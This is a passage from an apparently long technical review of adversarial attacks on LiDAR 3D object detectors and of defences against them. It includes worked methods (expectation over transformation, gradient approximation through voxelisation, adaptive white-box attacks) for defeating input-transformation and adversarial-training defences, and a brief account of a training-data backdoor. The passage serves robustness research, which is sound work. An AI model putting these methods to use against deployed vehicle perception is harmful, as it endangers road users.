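Applying a rotation R to an attacked scan x+δ rotates the perturbation δ along with the clean scan x and removes none of it, since R(x+δ) = Rx + Rδ. If the detector were perfectly rotation-equivariant, rotating a scan would rotate the predicted boxes by the same angle and change nothing else. The defence would then rotate the boxes back and return exactly what the undefended detector returns for the attacked scan, so it would offer no protection. Any protection must therefore come from a real detector's imperfect equivariance.

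PointPillars uses a grid that stays fixed to the car when the defence rotates the scan, so rotation can move points into different pillars. Suppose an attacker has placed two points in the pillar that extends from 10.08 to 10.24 metres ahead and from 1.92 to 2.08 metres to the left. One point is at (10.10, 1.94) and the other at (10.22, 2.06). Their mean is the pillar's centre, and each is 6 centimetres from it along each axis, in opposite directions. After the rotation, the first point is 10.07 metres ahead, and the grid line at 10.08 metres runs between the two. Each point is now alone in its pillar, so its offset from the mean is zero. The first point's offsets from the pillar centre have also changed, from −6 and −6 centimetres to +7 and −7. The points therefore no longer produce the features for which the attacker chose their positions.

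Rotating a clean scan also changes which grid cells its points fall into. But detectors usually train on randomly rotated, flipped and rescaled scans, so they learn to detect a car however its points fall into the grid, whereas the perturbation only had to work for one arrangement.

Scaling provides a test of this account. Enlarging the cloud by 2.5 per cent moves a point 20 metres away by half a metre, or about three pillars, but widens a 10-centimetre gap between two points to only 10.25 centimetres. Scaling therefore shifts points into different pillars while barely changing the cloud's local shape. If tuning to the grid is what matters, PointPillars should gain a lot and detectors without a grid almost nothing. PointPillars gained 44.9 points, PointRCNN 1.4 and 3DSSD 0.3.

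The grid can't be the whole explanation, though. Rotation raised 3DSSD's score by 12.5 points and PointRCNN's by 11.0, although both detectors group points by distance, which rotation preserves. Rotation does change the x, y and z offsets that their learned layers take as input. The flipping result also suggests a cause beyond the grid. PointPillars gained 34.5 points from flipping, even though a flip keeps each pillar's points together if it exchanges left and right (the only sensible choice for a forward-facing detector) and the grid is symmetric about the car. Under those conditions, every pillar maps onto another pillar and only the signs of some values change.

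Transfer attacks give more evidence that perturbations are tuned to a particular detector. When Zhang and colleagues attacked PointPillars with shifts computed for the other seven detectors, it kept between 80.48 and 95.44 per cent of its mAP. PointPillars is therefore fairly robust to these shifts, although it is very weak against shifts of the same size computed for it. This is what one would expect if rotating the point cloud makes a detector's own worst-case perturbation act like one computed for another detector.

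The white-box attacker avoids the problem by computing the shifts for the turned scan. Because a rotation changes no lengths, the turned perturbation u = Rδ has the same budget B as δ, and with the true boxes turned as well,

$$\max_{\delta \in B} L\big(f(R(x+\delta)),\, Ry\big) = \max_{u \in B} L\big(f(Rx+u),\, Ry\big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary attack on the undefended detector in a rotated scene. The attacker finds u, rotates it back and applies it to the real scan. For example, if a point should move 10 centimetres forward in the rotated scan, the attacker moves the original point 9.2 centimetres forward and 3.8 to the left. A fixed rotation that the attacker knows can therefore help only if the detector is more robust in rotated scenes, and the half point in the table suggests that it is barely more robust, if at all. The same argument applies to flipping. With scaling, the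 budget changes by 2.5 per cent, from 10 centimetres to 10.25.

The other transformations are harder to test properly. Rounding gives the attacker no useful gradient, and neither does the yes-or-no decision to delete a point. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), a study of image classifiers, warns that such steps can make an evaluation misleading. This hardly affects the conclusion about rounding, because the white-box average is already within 0.3 points of the undefended average, and a better attack could only lower it. The figures for random sampling and outlier removal are less certain, because the attacker may have shifted the points after the deletion instead of before it. If so, a real filter might do somewhat better than 44.21 per cent.

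### Random noise and expectation over transformation

A known rotation is the same every time, but added noise differs from scan to scan, and a perturbation tuned to one draw may fail on the next. The attacker's answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to make altered images that still fool a classifier when the viewpoint changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned it against defences that transform their input at random. The method rests on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For a random transformation τ,

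$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\nabla f(\tau(x))\big]$$

The attacker estimates the right-hand side from a few draws at every step. For noise η on the coordinates, Zhang and colleagues changed the PGD step to

$$X^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\left(X^{t} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\frac{\nabla J(X^{t}+\eta)}{\lVert \nabla J(X^{t}+\eta)\rVert_2}\right]\right)$$

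where J is again the negative detection loss plus the distance penalty.

An invented step with two noise samples shows what the averaging does. The example uses a scan with a single point and ignores its height. The first coordinate points forward and the second points left. The step size α is ε/30, which is a third of a centimetre for a budget ε of 10 cm.

1. The attacker adds one draw of noise to the point and obtains the gradient (−3, 4). Its length is 5, so scaling it to length one gives (−0.60, 0.80).
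2. With another draw, the gradient at the same position is (−12, −5). Its length is 13, and scaling gives (−0.92, −0.38).
3. The mean of the two scaled gradients is (−0.76, 0.21).
4. Multiplying by −α gives the step, which is 0.25 centimetres forward and 0.07 to the right.

Both samples push the point forward, and most of that movement remains. Their sideways pushes are in opposite directions and largely cancel. Over many steps, the point drifts towards positions that harm the detector under most draws of the noise.

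Scaling each gradient before averaging departs from the identity above and can change the step. The mean of the unscaled gradients is (−7.5, −0.5). A step of length α along it would move the point 0.33 centimetres forward and 0.02 to the left, because the longer gradient dominates the mean. Scaling gives every draw equal weight, but it also shortens the step wherever the draws disagree. The paper doesn't give the number of noisy copies per step, which determines how good the estimate is.

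Even so, the attack cancelled the small benefit of the noise. The average score fell from 48.49 per cent in the gray-box test to 45.87, below the 47.29 of the detectors without a defence, and only Part-A² scored higher with the noise than without it. This is unsurprising, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per coordinate moves a point by about 1.6 centimetres on average, while the attacker can move it by up to 10.

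*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had reported a similar result for images years earlier. Random input transformations at first looked like an effective defence for networks that assign a class to each pixel, but the improvement disappeared when the attack averaged its gradient over 10 random transformations. For transformations with no usable gradient, the attack computed the gradient as if they had left the image unchanged.

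Zhang and colleagues didn't test rotation by a random angle, the obvious next step for a defender. An attacker could use EOT there too, by drawing several angles at each step, computing the gradient on each rotated scan, and rotating the gradients back before averaging them. Finding one perturbation that works at many angles is harder than finding one that works at a single angle, so random rotation might keep some of the gray-box gain, though how much is hard to predict. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue from theory and experiments that random transformations of the input are a flawed defence, and in slides on the work Gao describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance. Random rotation should involve this trade-off because a detector has to give nearly the same answer at every angle to be usable with it, but the closer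 the detector comes to doing so, the less the rotation disturbs an attack.

### Removing and adding points

The transformations made little difference when the attacker deleted 2 per cent of the points. The average was 62.27 per cent without a defence, and with the seven transformations it ranged from 60.77 (outlier removal) to 63.28 (scaling). The best result, 63.49 per cent, came from training with an augmentation method that drops and mixes parts of objects. Outlier removal and random sampling lowered the average slightly, and Zhang and colleagues point out that both remove still more points.

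Rotation can't restore deleted points, and the choice of points to delete seems much less specific to one detector than the direction of a shift. Deletions computed for PDV left SECOND with 47.90 per cent of its mAP, while those computed for SECOND itself left 67.92 per cent. PointPillars withstood shifts computed for other detectors well, but kept only 49 to 68 per cent of its mAP under deletions computed for them. Under deletions computed for PointPillars itself, rotation barely changed the score, which was 64.47 per cent with rotation and 65.14 without. This fits the idea that rotation works by disrupting the attacker's tuning to a particular detector, because deletions depend less on that tuning.

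The transformations also helped against added points, though this attack was weaker to begin with. Scaling raised the average from 81.89 to 87.58 per cent, and rotation and flipping each raised it to a little over 86. The effect varied a great deal between detectors. Flipping raised 3DSSD from 68.27 to 84.34 per cent but lowered Part-A² by almost six percentage points.

In the most telling result, rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre raised PointRCNN's score from 72.86 to 90.41 per cent, even though it moved each point by less than 9 millimetres. Because such a small change mostly undoes the attack, the attack must depend on very exact placement. An attacker who expected rounding could look for placements that still work after rounding.

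Outlier removal raised the score by only 1.7 points, although it seems a natural remedy for added points. It used only 20 clusters for a whole street scene, so a typical cluster is many metres across, and a copied point that has moved at most 30 centimetres rarely counts as an outlier.

All of these results for deleted and added points are gray-box. Zhang and colleagues ran the white-box test only for shifted points, and only on KITTI. A white-box attack that deletes or adds points would probably get past rotation and flipping, because the attacker can choose the change in the turned scan and make the corresponding change in the original just as easily. It is not known whether the other transformations would stop such an attack.

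### What later work makes of the result

Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple transformations help little once the attacker knows about them, citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay safe when everything except its key is public. The white-box scores support this conclusion, but they don't show how robust the detectors are, because PGD is a weak attack on several of the voxel-based ones.

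Parsons and Li (2026) rely on this conclusion in *MIRAGE*, which studies a different threat. Their attacker plants a backdoor by adding a cluster of 250 optimised points to cars in a few training scans (16 of 3,260 in the main experiment). After training, placing the same cluster on a pedestrian or cyclist made PointPillars detect a car in 73 per cent of trials. On defences, they repeat that rotation is the strongest transformation on average and that no transformation helps much against an attacker who knows about it. They add that deleting points is risky for pedestrians and cyclists, who reflect few laser pulses at a distance.

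But Parsons and Li tested no defences against their attack, so their paper cites the earlier result without confirming it. The result may not apply to their attack. Rotation helped against shifts that depended on the orientation of the scan, whereas their cluster is roughly spherical and they optimised it on cars facing many directions. Their cluster would probably still work after a rotation, even if the attacker did not know about the defence.

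*LiDAR-SHIELD* independently repeated the undefended baseline, running the shifting attack on KITTI with the same budget, step size and number of steps. The mAP ratios were 10.59 per cent for PointPillars and 65.48 per cent for SECOND, compared with 7.28 and 70.80 per cent in the original. On simulated scans, they were 3.46 and 73.21 per cent. Its experiments include no defence, so they don't test the gap between gray-box and white-box scores.

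Neither of these 2026 papers used a detector newer than the eight in the original study. The size of a gray-box gain could be quite different on a current model, because it depends on how closely an attack can be tuned to that model's grid and features. The white-box argument applies to any detector, because an attacker who knows the angle of a fixed rotation is attacking the undefended network on a rotated scene.

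## White-box tests that overstate robustness

A white-box attacker knows the whole defended system but may still search poorly for inputs that make it fail. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and where that gradient is misleading, an attacker who has every weight may do less damage than one who has never seen the detector. The white-box score then overstates the defended system's robustness.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

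A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current scan. PGD works only if that slope also predicts, at least roughly, how the loss changes when points move a few millimetres. Gradient masking is the condition in which this prediction fails although damaging inputs exist within the budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence causes by its design. They distinguish three forms:

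- Shattered gradients arise when a step has no derivative or an incorrect one, as with rounding.
- Stochastic gradients arise when a defence draws random numbers. Expectation over transformation is the remedy.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, for instance when a defence runs a network many times in a row.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences for image classifiers, all from one 2018 conference and all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks designed for the cause of the obfuscation, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model that each defence's developers had set.

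A tester can often detect masking without understanding its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it, none of which could occur if the search had found the worst case.

1. A black-box attack does more damage than the white-box attack. The white-box attacker could have used the same perturbation.
2. An attack with one step does more damage than an attack with many. The longer search has probably got stuck in a local optimum.
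3. An attack with an unlimited budget falls short of full success. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the scan with one of an empty street.
4. A larger budget doesn't do more damage, even though every shift allowed at 5 centimetres is also allowed at 10.
5. Random sampling within the budget finds damaging inputs where the gradient attack finds none.

Any of these signs shows that the search is poor, but a search with none of them may still be poor. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking.

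### Approximating the gradient on the backward pass

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let f be the network and g a defence in front of it that changes its input only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, but has no useful derivative. The attacker computes the loss as usual, with the defence in place. On the way back, the attacker treats g as if it had left its input unchanged:

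$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose that g rounds coordinates to whole centimetres and a point lies 1,023.1 centimetres ahead of the car, which rounds to 1,023. A tiny shift doesn't change the rounded value, so the true derivative is zero and PGD doesn't move the point. With BPDA, the attacker takes the network's gradient at 1,023 and uses it to move the original point by a third of a centimetre. After one step the rounded value is still 1,023, but after two the point is at about 1,023.8, which rounds to 1,024. Because the gradient is only approximate, the attack often needs more steps.

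The method also works for a step inside the network. The attacker keeps the original step on the forward pass and replaces it with a similar smooth function only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack was either far less effective or failed completely.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each colour value of an image into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and tested it with their own attack for discrete inputs, under which the classifier kept 80 per cent accuracy. Perturbations transferred from another model had already reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, a warning sign that the white-box test overstated robustness. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell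 to 30 per cent. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50 per cent at the same perturbation limit, so the encoding had weakened the classifier even though the developers' white-box test had shown a large gain.

### Why voxels mislead PGD

Sorting points into voxels is a similar step, because it turns a continuous coordinate into a whole number. For a voxel of width s, a point with coordinate p goes into voxel number

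$$k(p) = \lfloor p/s \rfloor$$

along that axis. The derivative of k is zero inside a voxel and doesn't exist at its boundary. SECOND and most other voxel-based detectors then average the N points in a voxel V, which gives

$$f_V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p_i \in V} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_V}$$

This derivative captures only how a voxel's average changes while every point stays in its voxel. It leaves out the effects of a point crossing a voxel boundary, or of a voxel becoming occupied or empty. These changes matter a great deal to SECOND because its 3D convolution depends on which voxels are occupied as well as on the values in them.

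Zhang and colleagues used PGD to shift points by up to 10 centimetres but kept each point assigned to its original voxel. SECOND retained 98.63 per cent of its clean mAP, so changing the voxel averages did almost no harm. Nearly all of the damage that shifted points can do to SECOND must therefore come from points that change voxels, and the gradient gives the attacker no information about those changes.

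The gradient may even point the wrong way. For example, a voxel might extend from 0 to 5 centimetres along one axis and contain two points, at 1 and 4.5 centimetres, whose average is 2.75. If a higher average raises the loss, PGD moves both points forward. A shift of 1.5 centimetres puts them at 2.5 and 6, and the derivative predicts an average of 4.25. However, the point at 6 centimetres is now in the next voxel, so the average falls to 2.5. Shifting both points 1.5 centimetres backwards would put them at −0.5 and 3. The point at −0.5 would then be outside the voxel, so the average would rise to 3 and the loss would increase.

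This example ignores changes in the neighbouring voxels, but it suggests why reversing every PGD step strengthened the attack on SECOND. Zhang and colleagues found this result by trial and don't explain it in detail. The example also fits their experiments with wider voxels. At a budget of 10 centimetres, reversal strengthened PGD for voxels 5 and 10 centimetres wide but weakened it at 16 and 20 centimetres, where fewer points can reach a boundary.

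Software can block the gradient as well. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, one of the voxel-averaging modules has a line that turns off gradient computation, and they instruct users to disable that line before running an attack.

BPDA offers a more principled remedy than reversal. On the backward pass, the attacker could let each point belong partly to neighbouring voxels, with a weight that falls with the distance to the voxel's centre:

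$$w(p, c) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|p - c|}{s}\right)$$

In the voxel from 0 to 5 centimetres, a point at 4 centimetres would count as 0.7 in its own voxel and 0.3 in the next. Moving the point towards the next voxel would change these shares smoothly, so the gradient would include an estimate of the effect of crossing the boundary. The forward pass would still use the detector's real, all-or-nothing assignment. Because SECOND processes only occupied voxels, the attacker would also need to include empty neighbours on the backward pass, which takes extra memory. Zhang and colleagues didn't try such a substitute.

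### The signs in the results for SECOND

The table gives SECOND's mAP ratio on KITTI, in per cent, for each budget that Zhang and colleagues tried. For all three columns, they sorted the shifted points into voxels again, as a detector would in use.

| Budget | One step | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 40 reversed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 99.44 | 99.63 | 99.58 |
| 1 cm | 100.50 | 101.26 | 97.67 |
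| 3 cm | 102.01 | 99.71 | 95.12 |
| 5 cm | 103.09 | 101.78 | 91.95 |
| 7 cm | 99.82 | 103.19 | 85.74 |
| 10 cm | 91.58 | 93.77 | 70.80 |

Ordinary PGD shows two of the warning signs. Raising the budget from 3 to 7 centimetres increased the score, and at 7 and 10 centimetres a single step did more damage than 40 steps. A tester who ran only this attack at 7 centimetres would report that SECOND keeps 103.19 per cent of its clean mAP under a white-box attack. Reversal lowers that figure to 85.74 per cent and removes both warning signs from the PGD results.

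The black-box sign is the one left to check. Zhang and colleagues transferred perturbations from the other seven detectors, the segmentation network mentioned earlier, and detectors trained on Waymo instead of KITTI. They used several search methods for the segmentation network and the Waymo detectors, and the table shows the most damaging result for each. The perturbation budget is 10 centimetres throughout.

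| Detector | Direct PGD | From another detector | From the segmentation network | From a Waymo detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80 | 49.77 | 41.92 | 84.03 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.24 | 58.47 | 54.63 | 47.80 |
| Part-A² | 75.11 | 52.59 | 44.06 | 59.75 |
| PDV | 61.61 | 59.69 | 54.97 | 66.34 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80 | 50.65 | 37.68 | 78.12 |
| PointPillars | 7.28 | 80.48 | 76.56 | 90.69 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 55.52 | 52.69 | 37.07 |
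| PointRCNN | 14.44 | 56.67 | 51.68 | 40.60 |

For every detector that uses voxels, at least one transferred attack did more damage than direct PGD. The difference is large for SECOND even when both attacks use PGD: it scored 48.09 per cent under perturbations from the segmentation network and 70.80 per cent under the direct attack. Among the detectors, PointRCNN was the most effective source of transferred perturbations. It processes points without a grid, so each point has its own gradient. Attacks on SECOND are stronger when they use PointRCNN's gradients instead of SECOND's own.

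The bottom three rows show the normal pattern, in which direct PGD is far more effective than any transferred attack. PointPillars is one of the three, although it also sorts points into a grid. It keeps separate features for each point, including the offsets that make it so vulnerable, and the gradient through those features was evidently good enough for direct PGD to work.

Results depend on the search method even among direct attacks. PGD left PDV with 61.61 per cent, while a variant with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, left it with 48.93. On Waymo, one step of PGD lowered Voxel-RCNN's mAP to 56.73, and 40 steps lowered it no further (56.74). PointPillars' mAP fell from 27.87 after one step to 2.82 after 40.

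The average score of the eight undefended detectors at 10 centimetres drops from 47.3 to 32.6 per cent if we take the lowest score that Zhang and colleagues published for each. The voxel-based detectors still score higher than the rest, at 42 to 49 per cent, but mostly under attacks that were not computed against them. A direct attack with a usable gradient would probably lower those scores.

### Reading adaptive tests on voxel-based detectors

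The white-box tests of rotation, flipping and the other transformations used the same PGD attack, so they share its weakness. With rotation, the gray-box and white-box scores differ by 4 to 6 points for the four purely voxel-based detectors, by 9 and 12 points for PointRCNN and 3DSSD, and by 52 points for PointPillars. The small gaps are more likely due to a weak white-box attack than to a defence that resists an attacker who knows about it. SECOND's white-box score with rotation is 70.56 per cent, more than 20 points above the undefended detector's score under perturbations transferred from PointRCNN.

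The white-box scores of voxel-based detectors are therefore best read as upper limits on their robustness. The argument against a fixed rotation still holds, because it rests on geometry and on the results for detectors with usable gradients. But the white-box tests can't justify ranking defences on SECOND or Voxel-RCNN by differences of a few points, or claiming that a voxel-based detector with some defence is safer than a defended PointPillars.

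Chandorkar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that PGD and its one-step relative do not account for the sparsity of LiDAR data, the physics of the sensor or the non-differentiable sorting of points into voxels and pillars. The results above support this criticism for SECOND, but it is too strong as a general rule because PGD works very well against PointPillars. The attack therefore has to be judged separately for each detector.

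A proper adaptive attack requires more than running PGD through the defended system. Athalye and colleagues say the attacker must design it after the defence is complete, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defence changes afterwards, the attack must be redesigned. They also reject limits on computing time, and their own attacks used between 100 and 10,000 steps, while Zhang and colleagues used 40.

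Another recommendation is to run many attacks and keep the most damaging one for each input. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on one half of the test images and attack B on the other half. Either attack alone gives a measured accuracy of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can choose between them reduces it to zero. For SECOND, the attacks would include PGD in both directions, the momentum variant, perturbations from PointRCNN and the segmentation network, and an attack that replaces the voxel assignment with a smooth substitute.

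### Adversarial training and BAFT

Zhang and colleagues regard adversarial training as more promising than transforming the input, because it changes the detector itself. In its standard form, training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

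The inner maximum of adversarial training is a white-box attack on the current weights, and the trainer has to repeat it as the weights change. If that attack is weak, training can lower the loss either by making the detector robust or by making its gradients so misleading that the attack fails. Athalye and colleagues mention networks that have learned gradients pointing in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues gave the inner attack a single step. It could shift points by up to 5 centimetres, with the same limit for copies of added points, and for deletions it removed 2 per cent of the cloud. They list a step size of one thirtieth of the budget for their attacks and mention no other for training. If training used the same step size, a single step would move a point by less than 2 millimetres, and most of the shift would come from PGD's random start.

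Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean data, so they propose a variant, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT). It computes one loss on the clean scan and another on the attacked scan, then gives more weight to whichever is higher. The losses first become two numbers that add up to one:

$$(p_{clean},\, p_{adv}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(-L_{clean},\, -L_{adv}\big)$$

A number close to one marks the easier scan. The weights follow from

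$$\tilde{w}_j = -(1-p_j)^{\gamma}\,\log p_j + \zeta, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tilde{w}_j}{\tilde{w}_{clean} + \tilde{w}_{adv}}$$

where j stands for clean or adv, γ is 2 and ζ is 0.5. The total loss is

$$L_{total} = w_{clean}L_{clean} + w_{adv}L_{adv}$$

If the clean loss is 1 and the loss under attack is 2, p is 0.73 for the clean scan and 0.27 for the attacked one, and the unnormalised weights are 0.52 and 1.20. After normalisation, the clean scan gets 30 per cent of the weight and the attacked scan gets 70 per cent. The constant ζ keeps the easier scan from losing nearly all of its weight. If the losses are equal, each scan gets half the weight.

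The next table gives mAP on KITTI, not mAP ratios, with a test attack of 40 PGD steps and 10 centimetres.

| Detector | Normal training, clean / attacked | Adversarial training, clean / attacked | BAFT, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 / 49.30 | 65.62 / 84.99 | 70.35 / 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 / 59.67 | 73.19 / 69.71 | 76.61 / 78.42 |
| PDV | 75.91 / 46.77 | 71.65 / 87.61 | 74.34 / 76.61 |
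| Part-A² | 74.85 / 56.22 | 72.68 / 83.29 | 74.12 / 82.11 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 / 35.37 | 73.31 / 60.53 | 75.23 / 67.48 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 / 4.90 | 64.69 / 47.16 | 65.16 / 44.94 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 / 13.63 | 69.90 / 34.67 | 71.33 / 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 / 10.49 | 70.94 / 38.36 | 72.27 / 35.24 |

On average, adversarial training raised mAP under attack from 34.5 to 63.3 and lowered clean mAP from 72.1 to 70.2. BAFT reached 61.7 under attack and 72.4 on clean data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness remarkably with some loss of accuracy, and that BAFT largely prevents this loss.

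### Why retrained detectors score higher under attack

Adversarially trained SECOND has an mAP of 65.62 on clean scans and 84.99 on attacked ones. PDV and Part-A² also score higher under attack, as does Voxel-RCNN with BAFT. These four are the purely voxel-based detectors in the study. An attacker can always leave the scans unchanged, so 84.99 overstates SECOND's robustness to a white-box attack, which is at most 65.62.

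Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attack on the retrained weights. Their released script attacks the detector whose weights file it is given, so recomputing would have required little more than naming a different file, but that doesn't show they did it. If they reused the scans computed for the old weights, the test was gray-box.

The scores don't show whether the attack was rerun on the retrained detectors either. After adversarial training, PointPillars kept 73 per cent of its clean mAP on adversarial scans, PointRCNN 54 per cent and 3DSSD 50 per cent. With normal training, the same detectors kept slightly more under the strongest perturbations transferred from other detectors. Scans made to attack the original detectors could produce such scores, since a retrained detector may resemble its original version more than it resembles other designs. A new attack could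 also produce them if the retrained detectors had become moderately robust.

Label leakage may be one cause of the scores above clean mAP. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described this effect in image classifiers trained on examples made with a single gradient step. The classifiers were much more accurate on new examples of this kind than on clean images. The attack uses the true label to choose its direction, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. They therefore advised against testing with one-step attacks that use the true label. The effect disappeared when both training and testing used a one-step attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely.

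*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation. Its experiments produced the same effect with attacks that had no access to the true labels. In networks trained on one-step examples, an attack step meant to raise the loss can lower it, and the paper treats leakage as a natural result of such training. Either account could apply to the 3D detectors, which were also trained on one-step examples. A detection loss also depends on the position, size and heading of the true boxes, so its gradient could reveal more than the class label.

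Leakage is an inferred explanation for SECOND's score, and it may be wrong because the classic cases involve one-step attacks at test time, whereas this test used 40 steps. For leakage to occur, the longer attack would have to leave a pattern similar to that of a single step. This is conceivable in a voxel-based detector, where all the points of a voxel move together, but Zhang and colleagues report nothing that would confirm it.

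The reversed steps offer a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose them because they did more damage to normally trained voxel-based detectors, and kept them for later experiments. Retraining may have changed how the gradient relates to the loss. If ordinary steps raise the loss after retraining, reversed steps lower it, and the attack moves points to where the detector finds the true boxes more easily. Something similar had already happened with normally trained SECOND using 20 cm voxels, whose mAP rose slightly under reversed PGD. The reversed steps would also explain why only voxel-based detectors show the effect.

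Running PGD in both directions on the new weights would test this explanation. Perturbations from PointRCNN or the segmentation network would also test it, because their direction doesn't depend on SECOND's gradient. If retrained SECOND scored well against all of these attacks, it would be reasonable to say that training had made it more robust.

Until then, the comparison between BAFT and ordinary adversarial training is doubtful for voxel-based detectors. Zhang and colleagues also trained PDV on the plain sum of the clean and adversarial losses, and it scored 72.48 under attack and 73.59 on clean data. They count this as 15 points less robust than adversarial training, which gave 87.61 under attack. But the adversarially trained PDV scored only 71.65 mAP on clean data, 16 points lower than under attack, so the difference between the two methods may come largely from whatever makes the attack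 raise the score. The results for PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN are more believable, since attacks on these detectors showed no signs of masking before retraining and the new scores stay well below clean mAP. If the attack was regenerated for the retrained detectors, their gains in robustness are real but partial.

Training against point deletion produced smaller, more credible gains. Average mAP under attack rose from 45.0 to 51.2 with adversarial training and to 51.3 with BAFT, and no detector scored higher under attack than on clean data. BAFT also raised clean mAP for all eight detectors. Deletion uses only the size of each point's gradient, not its direction, and a deleted point can't move into the wrong voxel.

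Against added points, the training harmed the two point-based detectors. PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.62 to 36.93 and its mAP under attack from 56.80 to 30.35. BAFT limited the loss, to 63.14 and 54.54, but the detector was still worse than without any defence. (The scores of the undefended detectors in this comparison match those for a freedom of 1 metre, not the 30 centimetres of the main experiments.)

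BAFT may be useful even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested the retrained detectors on scans with simulated sensor faults and weather, which are not generated by following a gradient. After BAFT with deleted points, SECOND gained 3.12 points of mAP on scans with missing laser beams, 3.58 on scans that lacked half of each object's points, and 0.88 in simulated snow.

### Evidence from other work on adversarial training

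The problem with one-step training is well known for images, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that gradient masking was the main source of such training's apparent robustness. By contrast, Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in a classifier trained with multi-step PGD, and their attacks didn't disprove its developers' claims. The classifier kept over 70 per cent accuracy at a colour change of up to 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cascade adversarial training, which takes multi-step examples from a first network and adds one-step examples while training a second, kept about 16 per cent. A detector trained with the full 40 steps might therefore give very different results from those in the table, but training it would take many times the computation.

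Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues try to avoid an explicit search for the worst perturbation in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* (2024). They add a term to the training loss that penalises the mutual information I(ρ; y′) between the perturbation ρ and the detector's output y′, which measures how much the output depends on the choice of perturbation. They derive the bound

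$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Delta P_e] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(\rho;\, y')}$$

where ΔP_e is the change in the probability of an error. They report mAP gains of 5 to 10 per cent under attack for SECOND, PointPillars and a third detector, TED.

The bound is weaker than it looks because mutual information compares the output under one perturbation with the output averaged over all perturbations, while ΔP_e compares it with the output on the clean scan. A detector that missed every car under every perturbation would have zero mutual information but still fail completely. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments, which include classical gradient attacks such as PGD. For SECOND, a good score against those attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

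In *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) study point clouds of single objects. They identify gradient obfuscation as a major limitation of adversarial training, which they call the leading empirical defence, and find that it leaves the trained models considerably less robust against strong attacks. Their work covers recognition, not detection, so it can't show what happened to SECOND or PDV. It does make those detectors' scores harder to accept as evidence of real robustness, because adversarial training had already produced misleading gradients on point clouds.

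Sun and colleagues instead propose PointDP, which purifies the point cloud by passing it through a diffusion model. This is a generative network that learns to turn noisy data into clean data in many small steps. PointDP needs no adversarial examples for training, so it isn't specific to one kind of attack. In tests on six network designs with sixteen attacks, some of them adaptive, they report robustness 12.6 to 40.3 per cent better than that of earlier methods. But gradients can vanish or explode over the purifier's many steps, and a PGD attack that computes gradients straight through them may fail for that reason alone.

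## Denoising and purification defences, and how they were tested

The diffusion purifier PointDP cleans point clouds of single objects. A street scan is harder to clean because its points lie much further apart, and a distant pedestrian may have only a few. Purifiers for 3D detectors clean either the scan or the BEV features that the detection head turns into boxes.

### Cleaning the scan with a diffusion model

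To train a diffusion model, the developer adds Gaussian noise to clean data in many small steps, and the network learns to predict the noise. If x₀ is the original data and ε is standard Gaussian noise, the data after t steps are

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

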